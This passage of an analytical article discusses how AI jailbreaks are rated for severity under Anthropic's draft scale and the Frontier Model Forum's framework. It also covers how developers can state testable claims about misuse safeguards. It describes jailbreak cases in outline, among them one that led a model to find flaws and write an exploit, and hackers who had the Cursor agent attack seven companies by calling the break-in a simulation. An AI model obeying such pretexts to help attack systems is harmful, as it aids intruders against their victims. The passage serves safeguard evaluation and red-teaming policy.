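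The fix may not prevent much harm. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, an attacker may get the same help from it. The new classifier may therefore have done more to get the controls lifted than to reduce harm.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government imposed the controls.

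A developer can also narrow the margin. Anthropic later did this with Fable 5's biology classifiers, which now block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Software engineers rate security flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because organisations have to decide which cases to deal with first when a security problem will never be fully solved.

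Anthropic published a draft in July 2026, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, which is a form of marginal uplift.
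- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the problem soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if it produces a single output as serious as a previously unknown, severe flaw in widely used software. That last reason gives the software's owners some protection against a jailbreak being rated low only because it is narrow.

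Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021, to show how the capability gain can change over time. In the draft's example, someone jailbreaks a model so that it finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

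Suppose the jailbroken model finds the flaw 90% of the time. In 2021, the best alternative would never have found it, so the uplift would have been 90 percentage points. Today a scanner finds it practically every time, so the same output from the jailbroken model adds nothing.

A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the alternatives the assessors considered. The rating can also fall without anyone becoming safer. A server whose owner never fixed Log4Shell is still vulnerable, and attackers now have more ways to find it. A rating of zero means only that blocking this model's answer would do little to stop attackers.

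The rating could rise again if the only alternative were a rival's closed model and the rival improved its safeguards. A rise is less likely for the flaws in Amazon's report, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 also found them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

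The Forum's four components closely resemble Anthropic's. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Each gets a score from 0 to 3, and the total determines a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each component:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
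| **Capability scope** | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| **Ease of deployment** | A highly skilled person has to guide the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
| **Ease of discovery** | Takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

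The most important change is in the top score for capability gain. Anthropic's draft gives its top score of 4 when the output could have severe consequences and either matches an expert's or speeds experts up significantly. The Forum instead compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. Assessors who apply these descriptions literally could get odd results.

Suppose the best open-weight model can do 70% of a set of hacking tasks. Heron can do 72% without safeguards, and a jailbreak restores all of that ability. The jailbreak scores 3, although it gives attackers only 2 percentage points more than the open-weight model does. Now suppose a stronger model can do 95% of the tasks without safeguards, and 85% with safeguards and a jailbreak. That jailbreak would score less than 3 because it doesn't restore the model's full ability, yet it gives attackers 15 points more than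 the open-weight model does.

The two scales also differ on secrecy. Anthropic's draft scores discoverability as zero if a trusted person has reported the jailbreak and is keeping it confidential. The Forum's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, bases a zero on how hard the jailbreak is to find. The Forum's approach seems safer, because an attacker could independently find a simple jailbreak that a researcher had kept confidential.

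The Forum treats capability gain as the most important component. Tom's Hardware reports that it is both "a floor and a ceiling" for the other scores. Read literally, that would make all four scores equal, so presumably the Forum means that a low gain limits the final rating and a high one raises it. A jailbreak with no gain falls outside the system, but the Forum says this doesn't make it harmless. The developer should still handle it under its usual policies and the ordinary ratings for software flaws.

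### Scoring the Amazon finding

Neither scale existed in June, but the public accounts contain enough detail to try both on Amazon's finding. The Forum scores below are estimates:

| Component | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right | 0, if Anthropic's tests are right | Whether the technique could also uncover flaws that weaker models would miss |
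| **Breadth or scope** | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities | 1 or 2 | Whether finding flaws and exploiting one count as separate abilities |
| **Ease of use** | Between the extremes | 1 or 2 | How much of the work the researchers did by hand |
| **Ease of discovery** | Full score now | 3 now | How easy it was to find before the press described it |

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft and falls outside the Forum's system, regardless of the rest of the table. But if an assessor gave the technique 1 point for capability gain, its total on the Forum's scale would be between 6 and 8 out of 12. The finding would look moderately serious, mostly because the technique was simple and had become public.

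The scores for ease of use depend on whose account an assessor accepts. Anthropic says Fable 5 produced the exploit code itself in one case. Moussouris says the researchers turned the model's output into scripts manually, in several steps. If an attacker would need to do the same work, the jailbreak is less useful to a novice than Anthropic's description suggests.

The score for discovery would have been hard to decide on 11 June. Under Anthropic's draft, a confidential report from a trusted researcher scores zero, but a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public" gets full marks. Amazon's finding could have fitted both descriptions. Within days, people had described it publicly to show that it was trivial, which removed any doubt about the score.

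So under either scale, the dispute would have been mainly about the capability gain, which testers can measure. They could test jailbroken Fable 5, Kimi K2.7 and Mythos 5 on 50 programs whose flaws range from easy to very difficult. Mythos 5's results would show roughly what the underlying model can do with fewer safeguards. If Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 each found the same 20 flaws and Mythos 5 found 45, the technique would have given attackers nothing they couldn't already get from Kimi K2.7. If Fable 5 found 35, the government would have had good reason to worry, even though every flaw in Amazon's original report was easy.

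A score still wouldn't be enough to decide whether to withdraw a model. Both scales rate one jailbreak at a time, but the official who spoke to Axios was worried about everything a model at Mythos's level could do. A rating of CJS-0 for Amazon's technique doesn't indicate how serious the next jailbreak will be.

### Who should do the scoring

The developer has the most to gain from a low score, which can help it avoid a recall. A low score would also let Anthropic respond less urgently, since it plans to set the urgency of its response by its own scale. In June, Anthropic itself ran the tests that made its problem look minor. The results may well be right, and others could check them by giving the same code to the same models, but they would need access to Amazon's report.

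Outside testers have noticed this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers "contest severity" even when the jailbreak report comes from FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Developers have also influenced the scales. Techzine sees Anthropic's proposal as a bid to write the rules for the whole industry. Anthropic is also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that it helped write the Forum's version.

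The alternatives have interests too. The person who finds a jailbreak may get more money or attention if it scores highly. A company might want a competitor's model withdrawn. The government isn't clearly neutral either, since Axios describes the Fable 5 episode as part of a long-running conflict between the Trump administration and Anthropic.

The developer has to be involved in the rating, because assessors need access to the model without safeguards to apply the Forum's top score for capability gain, and the developer usually controls that access. It could give an outside tester that access and let the tester decide the score. Both should then publish all four scores, not just the total, because two assessors could each give a jailbreak 7 out of 12 while disagreeing completely about whether it gives attackers anything new.

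Government testers are one option. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House settled on a framework for such tests in August. A body that regularly tests many companies' models would already know much of what attackers could do with other models. But the American tests are voluntary, and after the Fable 5 suspension, a developer might not trust a score from the government that imposed it. Both sides might more easily accept a foreign institute such as AISI, or the independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

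Whoever scores a jailbreak also has to know about it. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks, so someone must first decide which ones are significant. If Anthropic decides alone, an outside tester may never see a jailbreak that the company has wrongly scored as zero.

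## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

Anthropic and the US government argued about Fable 5 without having agreed beforehand what would show that its safeguards had failed. A developer can avoid that kind of argument by writing its claim so that anyone can say, before testing starts, what result would make it false. For example, Heron's maker might claim that at most one persistent amateur in ten will get 100 usable scam letters out of Heron in four weeks. That claim would be wrong if half of a group of hired amateurs managed it. No result could contradict a claim like "Heron has strong safeguards against fraud".

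### The institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* recommends a five-step evaluation process. The institute published the document with a template of questions for developers to answer.

In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards have to achieve. The institute suggests starting by rewording the developer's existing rules for users. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. This shifts responsibility from the user to the developer, which has failed if a user gets past the safeguards.

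The reworded rule still covers every user and any amount of effort, so a single jailbreak refutes it. This is why the institute's advice to add the attackers and the assumptions is important. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or from carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI specified the harm, but "malicious actors" could mean a teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and the only indication of how much effort the safeguards should withstand is the word "robustly".

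Assumptions are facts that the claim depends on but that an attack on the model may not test. Heron's maker might assume that a banned amateur needs a day to open a new account. If a website starts selling ready-made accounts for $5, the claim may become false even though Heron hasn't changed and nobody has found a new jailbreak. The maker should write the assumption down as a number (one day) and check it regularly.

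In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The institute leaves out security against theft of the model and accepts that developers may hide commercially sensitive details from some readers. The list helps testers choose the right set-up. For example, if the fraud claim relies on bans, testers have to use accounts that Heron's maker can ban.

The third step is to collect evidence, which can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of requests or automated attacks. Red-teamers can attack all the safeguards together or one at a time. The institute considers it important for outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's.

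In the fourth step, the developer plans how to keep reassessing its safeguards, since new jailbreaks can weaken them after release. A fixed schedule isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute says new tests of a model may be needed, for example, when someone discovers a new way around safeguards or releases new software for running AI agents.

In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute recommends showing the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it, and sees value in publishing a version with sensitive parts removed. OpenAI did something similar for Astra. Its leaders used an internal report on the safeguards to decide on the release, and the company published a summary of it.

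### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

That summary is part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's cyber safeguards in one paragraph of its opening summary. The table compares that paragraph with OpenAI's fuller account, so some of the gaps on Anthropic's side may exist only because a summary is short.

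| Part of the claim | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, attacks on hardened targets, biological and chemical weapons | Cyber misuse, under the same policy as Opus 5 |
| **Attacker** | In cyber, "both well-resourced actors and smaller operations"; in biology, mainly a novice seeking a known pathogen | *Silent* |
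| **Effort** | "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak | *Silent* |
| **Outcome** | In biology, no repeated, tailored help; in cyber, no help with the harms above | No evidence found of a "critical-severity jailbreak" |
| **Tests** | Fixed prompts, adaptive conversations, automated searches, four private red-teaming organisations | A comparison with Fable 5.1 |

OpenAI names more of the parts, but nobody can test "considerable time and effort" without a number. One part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. That is the total for the search, but an attacker needs only the first jailbreak, which might have turned up after 500 hours or after 150,000. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place. If it published how many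 A100-hours it took to find the first one, readers could compare that with an attacker's budget. They would have to allow for OpenAI's advantage, since its red-teamers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

The four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock something that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. OpenAI defines success clearly but doesn't say how many hours these testers worked in total.

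The biology part is also less clear than it looks about which attackers it covers. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices pursuing known threats, and its Critical threshold concerns experts pursuing new ones. A trained biologist who wants help with a known pathogen fits neither description. OpenAI tested its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different attacker, and one of those attackers may be such a biologist. OpenAI doesn't publish the scenarios because they might help attackers, but it has shown them to selected outsiders.

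Anthropic often claims robustness by comparison with an earlier model. It says the safeguards in its newest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also calls Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

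A new jailbreak can't contradict that last statement, because it would still be true that Anthropic hadn't found one at the time. The statement also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. "Critical" is the highest of five ratings on Anthropic's draft scale, so if the word has the same meaning here, Fable 5.1 could have had many jailbreaks rated one level lower.

Testers could check the comparisons by running the same attacks on both models, but only if Anthropic defined "comparably". Suppose a developer calls a new model comparable if it lets through at most 20% more attacks than the previous one. After five such releases, the newest model could let through about two and a half times as many attacks as the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Comparing every version with the same early model would reveal this increase.

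Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic may have improved its classifiers so that they make fewer mistakes, or it may have narrowed the safety margin. The drop alone isn't enough to tell which, but an outside tester could find out by trying jailbreaks known to work on Fable 5.1 on Fable 5.2.

### How access changes the attacker

A model needs a separate claim for each group that can use it. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, would go to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. SC Media reported that an earlier Mythos model had been available to about 200 organisations. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification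 programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Attackers who want Fable's full help with hacking have to get past its classifiers, while those who want Mythos's have to get past the people who check applications or take over an approved user's account. Anyone claiming that Mythos is robust to misuse should therefore state how hard it is for an impostor to get in and how quickly Anthropic would notice. The claim should also cover every route to the model, because companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product, Claude Security, without joining the cyber verification programme. A thief who took over one of those accounts might get less than full access, but would not have to fool the programme's staff.

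Posing as a defender takes almost no effort when nobody checks. In August 2026, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that the break-in was only a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A company that verifies its users can ask for evidence that a model can't check in a conversation, such as proof of employment.

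For some tasks, an attacker with a stolen trusted account wouldn't need a jailbreak. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, Astra completed 92% of a set of tasks that involve writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI includes "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it considers, and it gives only standard access to members who don't turn on its stronger account security. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests.

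Large programmes are harder to protect. Suppose 20,000 people have trusted accounts for Heron, and each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being taken over in a year. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one is about 86%, compared with about 2% if there were only 200 accounts. A claim about verified access that was reasonable for a small pilot may therefore be wrong for the full programme, even if the company checks every applicant just as carefully.

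OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk, so a test on one of these accounts could make the model look more robust than it is for a new customer. Testers should state which kind of account they used.

A claim about jailbreaks has little meaning for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards. The developer can instead make a claim about what the model can do with its safeguards removed, for example that it raises a persistent amateur's chance of success by less than one percentage point over the best alternative. To test this, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself before publishing the weights. OpenAI already uses a "helpful-only" version of Astra for some of its biology tests. The claim also has to hold for as long as people can run the model.

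### Two claims for Heron

Heron's maker could use the four attacker levels to write one claim about fraud and another about biological weapons. Both would cover the public version of Heron 3, with the classifiers and bans in place on the date of the test.

> A persistent amateur has at most a 10% chance of getting 100 usable scam letters from Heron 3 if they work alone for up to four weeks, spend less than $30,000 and can use any public jailbreak.

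> **Weapons:** A team without government backing has less than a 50% chance of getting a correct answer from Heron 3, whole or in pieces, to any of twelve listed questions about making a biological weapon that could kill thousands. The team can have up to ten people, including skilled jailbreakers and trained biologists, with up to three months and $1 million.

The fraud claim allows 99 letters because one letter does little damage and the maker relies on bans to stop people who want many. The weapons claim allows no answers because a team with trained biologists may need only one answer. The maker shouldn't publish the twelve questions, but it can give them to an outside institute before testing starts, so that the maker can't swap a hard question for an easier one.

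A 50% chance of success is alarming in a weapons claim, and the maker would surely prefer to claim 5%, but a lower figure requires more tests. If we count testers instead of attempts in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 29 testers must all fail before the maker can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 10%. The fraud test therefore costs $116,000 if each tester works 160 hours at $25 an hour. The weapons test needs only five teams for a 50% claim, but a team of ten people working full time for three months at $100 an hour costs about $520,000, so the test costs $2.6 million. A 5% claim would need 59 teams and about $31 million, and there may not be enough qualified people to form that many teams.

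The maker could argue that the real chance is much lower than 50%, for instance because it gave its testers inside knowledge that attackers won't have. That may well be true, but it is a judgement, and the maker should present it separately from the test result.

| | Fraud claim | Weapons claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers left out** | Experts, gangs that hire them, state-backed teams and the company's own staff | State-backed teams, larger private groups, company staff and anyone using a verified biology account |
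| **Tests** | 29 paid amateurs with a current collection of public jailbreaks, on ordinary accounts that staff can ban; fraud investigators grade the letters | Five mixed teams with inside knowledge, on accounts the monitoring staff don't know about; outside biologists grade the answers |
| **Event that withdraws the claim** | A jailbreak becomes public that lets an unskilled person get 100 usable letters | Anyone outside the excluded groups gets a correct answer to one of the twelve questions |

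One successful attack wouldn't strictly disprove either claim, since both allow some chance of success. The maker should still withdraw the weapons claim after one, because the technique might work again and the next person to use it might not report it. One scammer's success is within the 10% that the fraud claim allows. The maker should withdraw the fraud claim if a jailbreak becomes public, because every persistent amateur can copy it. It can restore the claim once it has blocked the jailbreak and repeated the test.

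The maker should also announce the number of testers in advance. If each tester has a 10% chance of success, all 29 testers in a group will still fail about 5% of the time. A maker that secretly ran the test ten times would have about a 38% chance of getting at least one run with no successes, which it could then publish. If the maker wants to allow for one success, it can plan for 46 testers from the start.

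### Common faults

The easiest fault to spot in a claim is the failure to name an attacker. Readers then have to guess who is meant, so a bank may think that "bad actors" includes organised criminals when Heron's maker had only bored teenagers in mind.

Some claims name an attacker stronger than the testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A result from a fixed set of requests like this wouldn't be enough for Heron's maker to make the weapons claim, which covers teams that can revise their approach for three months. Testing Heron with 29 amateurs wouldn't be enough either, however many hours they worked.

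A success rate reported without the attackers' effort can be used to support any conclusion. OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its tests of Astra, in which automated attackers adapt over a conversation, by reporting results for different numbers of attempts. The model passes at a given number only if it gives no unsafe help in any of those attempts. Heron's maker could report its results the same way, using hours instead of attempts.

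Developers can also carry over results from one model to another that only looks similar. On OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks, three models from the same family refused these shares:

| Model | Severe biological prompts refused | Cyber prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 73.0% | 87.5% |

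Luna failed to refuse 27% of the biological prompts, while Astra failed to refuse 1.8%. OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers, so users of the full product would get fewer harmful answers. Even so, a claim based on Astra's refusals would be badly wrong for Luna. A claim based on one version of a model can also be badly wrong for an updated version with the same name.

The table also shows why success in one domain doesn't establish success in another. Luna did better than Sol on cyber prompts but worse on biological ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts but only 10.3% of the severe biological ones. OpenAI's attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, and the two sets may not be equally hard, so the figures don't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards were weaker than its cyber safeguards. But its cyber result alone would have been a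 poor guide to its biological one. GovAI recommends that developers break down their results by category of risk even within biology. Otherwise a company could reach a high average by doing well on the easy categories. GovAI also recommends reporting how often the safeguards block harmless requests.
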